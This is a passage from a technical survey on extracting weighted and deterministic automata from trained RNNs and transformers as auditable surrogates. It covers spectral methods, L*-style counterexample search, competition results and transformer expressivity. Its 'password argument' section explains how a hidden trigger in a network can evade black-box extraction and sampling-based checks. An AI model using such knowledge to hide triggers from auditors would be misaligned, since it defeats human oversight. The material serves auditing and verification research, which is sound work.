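This automaton is a good surrogate by several measures. No string's value is off by more than 0.0081, and the values add up to 0.974 instead of 1. After any prefix, both models make stopping more likely than another a, so the word error rate is 0 and the NDCG is 1. But the automaton greatly underestimates the probability of long strings, so it would badly mislead an auditor who used it to check how often the process runs on too long. It puts the probability of ten or more letters at 0.000035, which is 14 times lower than the true value of about 0.00049. For twenty or more letters, its figure is over 370 times too low.

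The small singular value gave no warning of this, because it measures error in the table's entries, and long strings have tiny entries anyway. The same is true of any table of string probabilities, since these shrink as strings get longer. (Tables of logits, which researchers have used for large language models, do not shrink in this way.)

### Experiments on recurrent networks

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on the 48 artificial PAutomaC problems and two real datasets. The PAutomaC data came from random probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models with 6 to 73 states and alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols. The real datasets were English verbs spelled letter by letter and fuel-consumption signals from trucks. The team trained an RNN on each dataset, built tables of up to 1,400 prefixes and suffixes from uniformly random strings, and extracted automata with up to 100 states.

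They divided the network's perplexity by the automaton's, so a ratio near 1 means that the two are close. On test strings, the best ratio was at least 0.93 for 45 of the 47 PAutomaC problems in their detailed results. It was 0.37 for problem 9 and 0.75 for problem 18. Results were less favourable on their other main measure, NDCG over the top five symbols. The best score was above 0.9 on 28 problems but below 0.8 on 12, and the lowest was 0.44. Some automata therefore had a good perplexity ratio but ranked the next symbols differently from the network.

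Eyraud and Ayache extended the work to 62 datasets by adding 14 problems from SPiCe, a next-symbol prediction competition. The added problems include natural language, software and biological data. They used larger networks, with 400 units in each recurrent layer, and tables of up to 3,000 prefixes and 3,000 suffixes. On PAutomaC, taking the prefixes and suffixes from the network's samples instead of uniformly random strings raised the average NDCG on the network's strings from 0.848 to 0.915. It also lowered the word error rate, as described earlier.

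Larger tables generally helped too, but computing time limited their size on SPiCe, where only three of the 14 problems finished with the largest tables. The researchers left out a fifteenth problem because it had 6,722 symbols, which is still a small vocabulary compared with a large language model's.

Quality fell sharply on the SPiCe data. On 13 of the 14 problems, even with the best settings for each, the automaton's top-ranked next symbol differed from the network's after more than half of the prefixes. Across all 14, the best word error rates on the network's own strings averaged 0.67 and the best NDCG scores averaged 0.56.

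Eyraud and Ayache also compared the automata with n-grams, simple models that predict the next symbol from the last few. They trained the n-grams on strings sampled from the network, totaling over 10 million symbols. On PAutomaC the WFAs did slightly better on most problems but did poorly on six. On problem 21, for example, the best WFA had a word error rate of 0.675 on the network's strings, compared with 0.288 for the best n-gram. All six came from machines with many states and large alphabets, and Eyraud and Ayache suspect that the tables were too small to capture the full rank. On SPiCe the n-grams were clearly better overall. Since a WFA can represent any n-gram, the extraction was at fault rather than the type of model.

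More encouragingly, the singular values on most datasets dropped steeply and then levelled off near zero, so Eyraud and Ayache estimated the rank from the point where the values flattened. The estimates ranged from 4 to 34 on PAutomaC and from 4 to 165 on SPiCe. Eyraud and Ayache conclude that the trained networks compute something close to a finite-state function, even on data that no finite-state machine produced.

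The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A steep drop can be partly explained by the likely strings having much larger entries in the table than the rest, as in the worked example. The estimated rank was often nearly as good as the best rank, but on PAutomaC problem 47 it gave a word error rate 0.59 higher. The SPiCe automata were poor copies of their source models at every rank the researchers tried.

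The best automata were also large, with an average rank of about 175. A WFA with 175 states and 20 symbols has over 600,000 weights, which is fewer than the 2 million in the networks' recurrent layers but too many to inspect by eye. An auditor would have to use algorithms to check the automaton.

### Negative values and sensitivity to noise

The algorithm can assign negative values to strings. In the worked example, suppose the network gave aaa a probability of 0.027 instead of 0.037 and the other entries stayed the same. Keeping both singular values would then give decay rates of about 0.36 and −0.69, and the automaton would assign aaaaaaa a value of about −0.0001. Step 4 divides by the singular values, so an error in the direction of the smaller one, 0.0083, becomes about 120 times larger. Keeping small singular values therefore makes the automaton sensitive to noise, but dropping them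 can make its values for long strings inaccurate.

Zhao and Poupart (2014), in *A Sober Look at Spectral Learning*, found that spectral learning of hidden Markov models from data often produced negative probabilities, though less often with more data and a more accurate choice of rank. They explain that the method's guarantees limit only the absolute error, so a string with a true probability near zero can get a slightly negative estimate. On their larger model, with 50 hidden states and 100 symbols, spectral learning did worse than expectation maximisation, an older method that repeatedly adjusts a model to make the data more likely.

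Querying a network removes the sampling noise that affected those experiments, but negative values remain when the table is too small or the network's true rank is higher than r. On 14 of the 47 PAutomaC problems that Ayache and colleagues list, the automaton with the best perplexity ratio gave negative values to more than 20% of the test strings. For problem 34 the figure was 41%, even though the ratio was 0.999. The best NDCG on that problem was only 0.57.

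The ratio stayed high because of how Ayache and colleagues calculated perplexity. They replaced each negative value with 10⁻³⁰ and weighted each string by its probability. A string with a probability of one in a million then adds only about 0.0001 to the exponent, however wrong the automaton is about it. They argue that the affected strings must be extremely unlikely, so treating a negative value as zero is a good approximation. This is true of each string individually, but on problem 34, even the automaton that did best on the network's own samples gave negative values to 37% of them, so such strings make up roughly 37% of the network's output. If an auditor treats those values as zero, the automaton will appear unable to produce strings that the network produces regularly.

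Zhao and Poupart describe a common way to repair negative values afterwards, which is to round them up to a small positive number and rescale all the values to add up to 1. This can increase the error, and the existing bounds for finite samples no longer apply. They conjecture that requiring non-negative weights from the start would make the problem NP-hard, because the corresponding matrix factorisation is NP-hard.

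### Choosing the table

As *A Maximum Matching Algorithm for Basis Selection in Spectral Learning* (2017) explains, if the smallest WFA for f has n states, some table of n prefixes and n suffixes has the full rank, which is enough for extraction, but the theory gives no practical way to find that table. The paper proposes an algorithm that picks prefixes and suffixes from a sample of strings. In its experiments on real data, the resulting tables were at least ten times smaller than those from the best alternatives, and the decomposition ran at least a hundred times faster.

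*Dimension-free Concentration Bounds on Hankel Matrices for Spectral Learning* (2013) supports using the largest table possible. It shows that when the entries are estimated from data, the error of the whole table depends little on its size, so the only good reason to leave strings out is to save computing time. Eyraud and Ayache's results with larger tables also support this.

For an audit, the choice of strings also determines which behaviour the automaton can reproduce. A table sampled from the network contains few of the unusual prefixes that an attacker might type. An auditor could add these prefixes by hand, but their rows would hold only tiny probabilities, so truncation would tend to discard them first.

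### The best approximation of a given size

Truncation gives the closest matrix of rank r to a Hankel matrix, but the result is usually not a Hankel matrix, so no function on strings matches it. With ε, a and aa as prefixes and suffixes, the table for the coin process contains the value of aa in three cells. Truncating the table to rank one leaves 0.0886 in row ε and column aa, but 0.0790 in row a and column a. A WFA extracted from the truncated table gives some compromise between these values, and it is not guaranteed to be the best automaton of its size.

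Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau (2021), in *Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling*, solve this problem for alphabets with a single letter. They measure error by the spectral norm, the largest singular value of the difference between the two infinite Hankel matrices. A theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein from 1971 says that the best Hankel matrix of rank k is as close to H in this norm as the best matrix of any kind:

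‖H − G‖ = σₖ

where σₖ is the largest singular value that a matrix of rank k has to leave out. The proof also shows how to construct G.

The theorem applies to infinite matrices, so Lacroce and colleagues query the network on strings of up to n letters and fill the rest of the table with zeros. From a singular vector of this table they construct a ratio of two polynomials, keep the part that corresponds to decaying sequences, and convert it into a WFA with k states. The error is then at most

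σₖ + 2 · (probability of strings longer than n)

and it approaches the optimum as n grows. The spectral norm also bounds the L2 distance between the two functions. This is a stronger guarantee than ordinary spectral extraction offers, and it holds for any language model over one letter, including a transformer.

But even the optimal automaton can mislead an auditor about rare strings, because the spectral norm, like the singular values, gives them little weight. For the coin process, the construction gives about 0.620 · 0.370ⁿ as the best one-state automaton. Its spectral error is only 0.015, but it understates the probability of ten or more letters about tenfold.

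The restriction to one letter is also severe, because the proof treats strings as whole numbers, which works only when length fully describes a string. In *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022), the same researchers restated the problem for larger alphabets, where the order of symbols matters. A version of the theorem guarantees that an optimal approximation exists there too, but they had no method for constructing it. A later paper, *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023), again covers only one letter.

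For larger alphabets, an extractor can instead build a large WFA and then shrink it. *A Canonical Form for Weighted Automata and Applications to Approximate Minimization* (2015) gives an algorithm that computes the singular value decomposition of the infinite Hankel matrix from a known WFA, rewrites the automaton so that each state corresponds to a singular value, and removes the states with the smallest singular values.

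### Growing the table during extraction

All of these methods fix the table before they see how well the automaton performs. In December 2025, Wickramasinghe and colleagues published a way to enlarge it step by step. Their algorithm extracts a WFA spectrally and divides the RNN's hidden states into clusters, which gives a second, cruder finite-state model. It then runs test strings through both models. When their outputs for a string differ, the algorithm compares them with the network's output. If the WFA's output differs from the network's, the algorithm adds the string's prefixes and suffixes to the table and extracts a new WFA. If the clustered model's output differs from the network's, it splits the clusters more finely. The algorithm stops when it finds no more differences larger than a chosen tolerance or runs out of time.

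This algorithm takes its search for counterexamples from query-based extraction of DFAs and PDFAs. It could find prefixes that random sampling misses, but it needs access to the hidden states. Wickramasinghe and colleagues had not yet implemented or tested it, so it is unclear whether it would do better on data like SPiCe.

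## Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Query-based extraction chooses its strings as it runs, whereas spectral extraction usually fixes them in advance. A query-based method proposes an automaton, looks for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, and uses that string to improve the automaton. Most such methods are versions of L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987.

### L* on a two-state language

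L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query returns the label of one chosen string. An equivalence query returns "yes" if a proposed DFA agrees with the target on every string, and otherwise returns a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

L* records labels in an observation table, a block of the Hankel matrix with labels as its entries. The table has a row for each prefix in a set S, and L* builds the states from these rows. It also has a row for each of these prefixes extended by one symbol, which shows where the transitions lead.

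Suppose a developer trains a network to accept the strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's, and L* is run on the network to extract a DFA. A DFA for this language needs two states, one for an even number of a's and one for an odd number.

1. Start with the empty string ε as the only prefix in S and the only suffix. The network accepts ε, rejects a and accepts b.
2. Check that the table is closed, meaning that the row of every extended prefix matches the row of some prefix in S. The row for a does not match the row for ε, so add a to S. The network accepts aa and rejects ab, and the table is now closed.
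3. Build a hypothesis with one state for each distinct row in S. Here an a switches between the accepting and the rejecting state, and a b changes nothing.
4. Submit the hypothesis to an equivalence query.

If the network has learned the language, the answer to the equivalence query is "yes" and L* stops. But a network that rejects only the strings with exactly one a would have given the same five labels. For that network, the equivalence query might return aaa, which the hypothesis rejects and the network accepts.

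L* adds a, aa and aaa to S and checks that the table is consistent, meaning that if two prefixes in S have equal rows, appending the same symbol to both gives equal rows again. The table fails this check. The network accepts both ε and aa, but appending a to each gives a, which it rejects, and aaa, which it accepts, so ε and aa cannot lead to the same state. L* separates them by adding a second suffix, a.

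| Prefix | Followed by ε | Followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| ε | accept | reject |
| a | reject | accept |
| aa | accept | accept |
| aaa | accept | accept |
| b | accept | reject |
| ab | reject | accept |
| aab, aaaa, aaab | accept | accept |

The table now has three distinct rows, and the resulting three-state DFA matches the network on every string. If the equivalence query had missed the difference, an auditor would have kept the two-state DFA and wrongly concluded that the network had learned what its developer intended.

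L* gives two prefixes different states only if the network has labelled them differently after the same suffix was added to both. Its hypothesis therefore never has more states than the smallest DFA for the target. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so if that smallest DFA has n states, L* makes at most n proposals.

### Why equivalence queries need a substitute

The extractor can answer any membership query by running the network on the string. It cannot answer an equivalence query this way, because the query covers infinitely many strings, and the hardness results described earlier rule out a practical exact comparison in general. Extraction methods therefore search for counterexamples instead. The extractor can confirm any counterexample by running the network on it, but the automaton may still be wrong if the search finds none.

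L* may also never finish. A network trained on a regular language can make mistakes that no finite automaton reproduces, in which case every hypothesis has a counterexample. Researchers therefore limit the time, the number of rounds or the number of states and keep the last hypothesis.

### Searching the hidden states

The 2018 method of Weiss and colleagues compares the hypothesis with a second, cruder model whose states are cells in the network's hidden-state space. When the two disagree, the method checks them against the network.

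The search explores the two models in parallel. Suppose two prefixes lead to the same cell but different states of the hypothesis. The hypothesis has no redundant states, so it accepts some suffix after one prefix and rejects that suffix after the other. The search runs the network on each prefix followed by that suffix. If the network contradicts the hypothesis on either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell is too coarse, and the search splits it in two with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between sets of points.

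The search begins with a single cell that covers the whole space. The first split cuts along many dimensions at once (ten in the experiments), and each later split adds one cell. This keeps the second model small. On the same networks, a fixed grid with two intervals per dimension often produced more than 60,000 states, and extraction did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

The method worked well on small regular languages. For each network trained on one of the seven Tomita grammars, it recovered the correct DFA in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on 54 random DFAs and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases the method stopped with a DFA for exactly the language the network had been trained on. In one case it accepted a two-state DFA that was a poor match.

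They then compared their search with random sampling on two networks that recognised balanced parentheses mixed with letters. No DFA can recognise this language at every nesting depth, but each counterexample let L* build a DFA that handled one more level. The DFAs reached depth eight with the hidden-state search and depth two or three with random sampling. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string, which the network accepted despite having classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

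Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored perfectly on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one the researchers had supplied. Weiss and colleagues describe such failures as "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect test scores.

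Extraction did not produce a usable surrogate for the email network. After 178 seconds, L* produced a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random, and the next round ran out of time. The search was still useful for finding the network's mistakes. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) builds on this by checking a property during extraction rather than after it.

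The hypothesis and the cell model can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that either matches the network. Dividing the space differently, for example with the hyperplanes that Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud use for DFAs, does not remove this problem.

### Random sampling with a guarantee

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, replace the equivalence query with random tests that give a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final DFA disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of strings from the sampling distribution. To achieve this, the extractor tests the t-th hypothesis on

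mₜ = (1/ε) · ( ln(1/δ) + t ln 2 )

fresh strings. This is the sample size from the earlier section on clean tests, plus a term for the number of attempts. The extra term limits the chance of wrongly accepting the t-th hypothesis to δ/2ᵗ, and these chances add up to at most δ however many hypotheses L* proposes. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first hypothesis needs about 5,300 tests and the tenth about 11,500.

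This is the only substitute described here with such a guarantee. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, warns that the guarantee can create a "false sense of security" if people use the network on strings unlike those in the sample.

### Tests guided by the hypothesis

Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the current hypothesis to design the test strings. A typical string starts with a prefix that leads to a chosen state of the hypothesis, continues with random symbols, and ends with a suffix that distinguishes states of the hypothesis. The method is still black-box, but its test strings reach states that purely random strings seldom visit.

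Muškardin compared the three kinds of search on networks that had learned the Tomita grammars with perfect training and validation scores. Each extraction had 500 seconds. These are the sizes of the resulting DFAs:

| Grammar | Hidden-state search | PAC sampling | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| Tomita 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| Tomita 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
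| Tomita 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| Tomita 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| Tomita 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Two of the methods stopped at the five-state DFA for the Tomita 3 grammar, which suggested that the network had learned the grammar perfectly, but guided tests showed that it had not. All three methods stopped at the grammar's DFA only for Tomita 4, the language of strings without 000. The hidden-state search also stopped too early on Tomita 7, returning two states for a language that needs five.

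Muškardin uses the DFA's size as a measure of accuracy, because every counterexample is a real disagreement between the DFA and the network and makes the DFA larger. Size shows which search finds more disagreements, but a larger DFA is not necessarily more faithful, especially when a time limit cuts the extraction short. For example, the DFA for the email network had 134 states and was almost useless.

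In a separate run on Tomita 3, random sampling took 33,929 tests to find an error in the five-state DFA, while guided testing took 1,428. Such errors can be so rare that the DFA could meet a PAC guarantee of 0.001 on random strings and still differ from the network. After this first error, guided testing found each of the next six within 124 tests, because the enlarged hypothesis directed it to regions where the network behaves oddly. An auditor might prefer the small DFA as a description of typical behaviour, but would need guided tests to find failures.

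Guided testing also quickly refuted DFAs that had passed the PAC test. For a network trained on balanced parentheses, it took about 166 tests on average to find a counterexample to a DFA that random sampling had accepted with ε = 0.001. If the disagreement rate was at most 0.001, random sampling would have needed at least 1,000 tests on average.

### The TAYSIR competition

TAYSIR was a 2023 competition to extract simple surrogates from trained RNNs and transformers. Entrants received the networks and some validation strings, but were not told what task each network had learned. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry, which used L* and a related algorithm, KV. KV adds one state per round, so it is easy to stop at a chosen size.

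Five of the 11 classifiers behaved like DFAs with two to nine states, but even for these, the extracted DFA depended on how strong the tests were. One eight-state DFA scored 100%, but stronger testing produced a DFA with ten states. For another classifier, an 18-state DFA had an error rate of only 0.0002% on the hidden evaluation set, yet stronger tests produced many counterexamples and the DFA grew substantially.

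Some networks had no small exact DFA but were easy to approximate. For three of them, Muškardin and colleagues stopped KV after 200, 500 or 1,500 rounds, and the resulting DFAs had error rates of 0.014% or less. In another case, enlarging the DFA from 200 states to 7,708 reduced the error only from 0.12% to 0.075%. The method failed on one classifier, whose DFA kept growing without becoming more accurate, and the team found no meaningful structure.

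The second track used ten networks that output numbers between 0 and 1. The team sorted the outputs seen on validation strings, divided them into 10 to 200 intervals, and treated each interval as a label. The resulting automata had 55 to 1,412 states and mean squared errors below one in a million. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because an automaton that always outputs zero also has a tiny squared error if most of the networks' outputs are tiny.

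### Learning a PDFA within a tolerance

The 2019 method of Weiss and colleagues applies L* to a network with numerical outputs by comparing probabilities within the tolerance described earlier, here written t, instead of using intervals. Each entry in its table is the probability of a string's last symbol given the earlier ones. The table starts with one column for each symbol and one for the stop symbol. Unlike the entries in a spectral table, these conditional probabilities do not shrink as strings get longer.

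The tolerance is necessary because two prefixes rarely lead an RNN to exactly the same distribution. An exact algorithm, such as the one in *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024), would keep adding states.

But equality within a tolerance is not transitive. Suppose that after three prefixes the network gives the symbol a probabilities of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, and that the tolerance t is 0.1. The first two prefixes match and so do the last two, but the first and third do not. "Being in the same state" is therefore not an equivalence relation. Matching alone does not divide the prefixes into groups, so the algorithm needs a rule for grouping them.

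1. Put prefixes with similar rows together.
2. Split any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol, since a PDFA must be deterministic.
3. Split the groups further until every two members of a group are within t of each other.
4. Repeat step 2, because step 3 may have broken determinism.

This always succeeds, since in the worst case each prefix becomes its own group. Each group becomes a state whose distribution is the average of its members' distributions, weighted by how likely each prefix is. However, the states depend partly on the procedure. In the example, the middle prefix could join either neighbour, and nothing in the network determines which.

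Mayr and colleagues later replaced the tolerance with a true equivalence relation on distributions. For instance, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and treat two distributions as equal if each symbol's probabilities fall in the same interval. Two prefixes then belong to the same state if adding any continuation to both leads to equal distributions. This relation is a congruence, which means that appending the same symbol to equivalent prefixes gives equivalent prefixes, so the states and transitions are well defined. The drawback is that two nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.499 and 0.501, count as different if a boundary between intervals, such as 0.5, separates them. Weiss and colleagues had considered intervals and rejected them for this reason.

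For an auditor, a more serious limitation of the 2019 method is that it may miss dangerous behaviour that occurs only after an unlikely symbol. RNNs seldom give an impossible symbol a probability of exactly zero, and following every unlikely symbol would fill the table with useless states. In most of the experiments, the algorithm therefore does not add a prefix if its last symbol has a probability below 0.01, and it uses a similar threshold for suffixes.

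### Results against spectral extraction

Weiss and colleagues extracted PDFAs from ten RNNs trained on SPiCe data and compared them with spectral WFAs and n-grams. The averages below use each method's best score on each problem. The four synthetic problems, which come from hidden Markov models, are averaged separately from the other six.

| Problems | Measure | PDFA | Spectral WFA | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
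| Four synthetic | WER | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Four synthetic | NDCG | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Other six | WER | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Other six | NDCG | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.91 |

The PDFAs beat the spectral WFAs on both measures for eight of the ten networks, but n-grams were best on all six of the less artificial problems. Seven of the PDFAs had close to the limit of 5,000 states, while the best WFAs had at most 450. Only one PDFA, the single-state automaton described earlier, passed its equivalence test.

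The method did much better on three small languages that require tracking an unlimited history, such as whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even. It recovered the original structures exactly, with nine, five and four states and a word error rate of zero. The best WFAs were almost as accurate but had at least 44 states, and the n-grams had error rates of 12% to 19%. So when a network has learned a small PDFA, this method can recover it in readable form. On realistic data, it produced large automata that predicted less accurately than n-grams.

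### Learning a WFA with regression

L* also has a version for WFAs, in which a row needs no new state if it is a weighted sum of rows already in S. *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains* (2019) uses the example f(aʲ) = 2ʲ − 1. With only the empty suffix, the rows for ε, a and aa are 0, 1 and 3. The row for a is not a multiple of the row for ε, so a joins S. The row for aa is three times the row for a, so the table is closed. The resulting WFA assigns aaa the value 9 instead of 7, so aaa is a counterexample. The algorithm then adds the suffixes of aaa as columns, which avoids the need for a consistency check. With these columns, the row for aa equals three times the row for a minus twice the row for ε, and the new two-state WFA computes f exactly.

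Okudono, Waga and colleagues apply this version to RNNs in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2020). They use singular values to decide whether a row is close enough to a weighted sum of the others, because a network's outputs are noisy. For the equivalence query, they fit a regression that predicts the WFA's state vector from the network's hidden state. The search uses these predictions to rank strings by how likely they are to be counterexamples. It does not extend a string if it has already examined enough others with similar predicted states. It also stops at strings longer than 20 symbols, because otherwise it might never end.

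Okudono and colleagues tested the method on RNNs trained to imitate random WFAs with 10 to 20 states. When the training strings were uniformly random, the mean squared error was about 0.00044 on outputs between 0 and 1, a typical error of about 0.02. A plain breadth-first search that tried up to 5,000 further strings per query did slightly better in about the same time. When the training data excluded certain patterns, the regression search was more accurate overall, though the breadth-first search did better in several configurations. The hidden states therefore gave only a modest advantage on these networks.

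They also extracted WFAs from a network that scored balanced parentheses by depth. The WFAs had a readable structure but were correct only to depth one or two, depending on the settings.

### The password argument

A small automaton can be extremely hard to find. For example, if a network accepts only one secret string of n symbols, the DFA for its language has n + 2 states. Of these, n + 1 record how many symbols have matched so far, from 0 to n, and the last is for strings that can no longer match the secret string.

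A membership query on any other string returns "reject" and rules out only that string. Finding the password can therefore take |Σ|ⁿ queries, where Σ is the alphabet. For a 40-bit password this is 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², which would take 35 years at a thousand queries per second. A true equivalence query on a DFA that rejects everything would reveal the password immediately, because the password is the only counterexample.

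The substitutes cannot do this. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, PAC sampling would test about 5,300 strings and almost certainly accept the DFA that rejects everything. The PAC guarantee would still hold, because this DFA and the target disagree on only one string in a trillion. Guided tests have no structure to follow, since the hypothesis has a single state. Muškardin notes that random sampling tends to stop too early on combination locks, which are automata of this kind. For an auditor, the password stands for a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

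One reply is that an auditor may be able to read the hidden states. An RNN that checks a password must be in a different hidden state after a correct beginning than after a wrong one, because the same ending leads to acceptance after the first and rejection after the second. An auditor who can recognise this difference can find the password one symbol at a time, which takes at most 80 tries for 40 bits. Numerical outputs could help in the same way if the score for acceptance rises with each correct symbol.

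However, the difference may not be recognisable, because a network could store the whole string and compare it with the password only at the end. Each prefix would then have its own hidden state, and nothing would show which prefixes belong to the password.

The existing searches would also struggle to start. The 2018 method of Weiss and colleagues begins with one accepted and one rejected example, and the accepted example here would be the password. Without it, L* proposes a single state that rejects everything, and the search begins with a single cell and meets no conflict that would make it continue. The regression search has a similar problem, because it compares hidden states through the current automaton, which has only one state. Access to the hidden states can make a trigger much easier to find, but a search that finds nothing does not prove there is no trigger.

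## Which automata a transformer can amount to, and how large they are

The password network has a small automaton that is hard to find. Other networks have only enormous automata, or none at all, so no search can produce a small exact one. Which case applies depends on the network's architecture and numerical precision.

An RNN with fixed precision has finitely many possible hidden states, so it always has an equivalent DFA. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin note in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that a hidden state with D coordinates of k bits each gives a DFA with at most 2^(kD) states. Even with 16 coordinates of 8 bits, this bound is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The smallest equivalent DFA may have far fewer states, because the network may never reach most of these hidden states and many of the others may be equivalent.

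A transformer has no hidden state of fixed size, so this argument does not apply to it. In practice, it accepts only strings up to some maximum length, so an automaton with one state per possible string could reproduce it. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 256,000, the number of states would have 1.2 million digits. Researchers therefore study idealised transformers that accept strings of any length, and ask which languages they can recognise.

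### Star-free languages and Parity

Ordinary regular expressions build languages from single symbols using union, concatenation and the star, which repeats a pattern any number of times. A language is star-free if some expression describes it without the star, using complement instead. (The complement of a language is the set of all strings outside it.)

The binary strings with no two 0s in a row form a star-free language. The set of all strings is the complement of the empty language, so we can describe the strings that contain 00 without a star, as "any string, then 00, then any string". The complement of that language is the set of strings with no two 0s in a row.

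Parity, the set of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, is regular but not star-free. Its DFA has two states, and every 1 switches between them. A regular language is star-free exactly when its smallest DFA has no such counting cycle, meaning that no string, read repeatedly, takes the DFA around a loop of two or more different states. A DFA without a counting cycle can record that a pattern has occurred or which symbol came last, but it cannot track whether a count is odd or even.

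### What hard and soft attention can recognise

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) covers transformers in which each attention head attends only to the highest-scoring position, or to the leftmost or rightmost one if several tie. The theorem in the title also assumes strict masking, so a position can attend only to positions on one side of it and not to itself. The transformer must also have no position embeddings, the extra inputs that usually indicate where each token stands.

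Two layers are enough to check whether a string contains two 0s in a row. In the first layer, each position attends to the one just before it and is marked if both symbols are 0. In the second, the last position attends to any marked position before it. The transformer accepts the string if neither the last position nor any earlier one is marked.

No number of layers lets a transformer compute Parity. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves this by fixing some of the input symbols so that they attract the heads' attention. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining symbols. A long enough string has remaining symbols beyond these, and flipping one of them changes the parity but not the output.

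Real transformers use soft attention, which averages over many positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) analyses soft-attention transformers with fixed precision, strict masking (each position attends only to earlier ones), and no position encodings. These transformers recognise exactly the languages whose smallest DFA never returns to a state after leaving it.

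This class is smaller than the star-free languages. It includes the language of strings in which a 1 comes somewhere after a 0, but not the language of strings with no two 0s in a row. The DFA for the second language leaves its start state on a 0 and returns on a 1. Without position information, soft attention can detect whether a symbol has occurred earlier, but it cannot pick out the most recent symbol. It also cannot count without limit, because if a head spreads its attention over too many positions, each weight rounds to zero.

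The restriction applies to a classifier that must accept or reject a whole string at its end. A language model can avoid producing 00 without attention, by giving 0 a probability of zero whenever the last token was 0. Li and Cotterell extend their analysis to language models and show that the same logic can describe them. A model with fixed precision has only finitely many next-token distributions, so every such model is exactly equivalent to some PDFA, though possibly a very large one.

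Other assumptions lead to other classes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) examines averaging hard attention, in which a head divides its attention equally among tied positions, with a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. The regular languages that these transformers recognise are the "soluble" ones. They include Parity but not, for example, tracking the order of five objects through a series of swaps. (The exclusion depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits.)

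| Attention | Positions and precision | Regular languages recognised | No two 0s in a row | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, strict masking | No position embeddings | Star-free | Yes | No |
| Hard, positions can also attend to themselves | No position embeddings | Star-free languages in which doubling a symbol never matters | No | No |
| Hard, strict masking | Periodic position embeddings | Star-free, plus conditions on position such as even length | Yes | No |
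| Soft, strict masking | No position encodings, fixed precision | Those whose DFA never returns to a state it has left | No | No |
| Averaging hard | Precision grows with the logarithm of length | Soluble | Yes | Yes |

Small changes to the arithmetic can also affect which languages a transformer recognises. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports that soft attention with fixed precision can recognise some additional star-free languages if it sums its terms from left to right with standard floating-point rounding. Under all the arithmetic models in the paper, however, these transformers recognise only star-free languages, so they cannot recognise Parity.

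Some idealised transformers have no equivalent finite automaton. If precision grows with string length, one attention head can average over the whole string and check whether more than half the symbols are 1s. A finite automaton cannot do this, because it would have to track a difference that can grow without limit. Yang and colleagues show that if a position embedding marks the middle of the string, hard attention can recognise the strings that consist of #, some number of a's, #, the same number of b's, and #, which no finite automaton can do either. A finite automaton extracted from either transformer can be correct only up to some length.

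### How large the automaton can be

Even when an exact automaton exists, it can be much larger than the transformer. Yang and colleagues describe a transformer for a lookup task in which letters and digits alternate. At each digit, it outputs the digit that followed the preceding letter the last time that letter appeared. The transformer can access earlier parts of the string, but an automaton has to store the latest digit for every letter in its state. With 26 letters and ten digits, each letter has 11 possibilities (one of the digits, or not yet seen). That makes 11²⁶ combinations, or about 10²⁷, and each needs its own state because any two lead to different outputs for some letter.

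The number of states in this example is exponential in the number of letters. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the gap can be doubly exponential. They construct hard-attention transformers whose size grows only polynomially with a number N, but whose smallest equivalent automata have more than 2^(2^N) states. They do this by making a transformer check a very long count.

1. Write the string in blocks, each with N binary digits, a symbol and a separator. At each separator, an attention head looks back to the previous one and checks that the binary number has gone up by one. With N = 4, counting from 0000 to 1111 takes 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in total.
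2. Let the count start again whenever it reaches its maximum. Each full count is now a row of 2^N cells, and the binary number in each block gives its column. To find the same column in the row before, a head looks for the most recent block with the same N digits.
3. Treat the symbols in a row as one long binary number with 2^N digits. The heads compare neighbouring cells and successive rows to check that this number also goes up by one at a time, from all 0s to all 1s.

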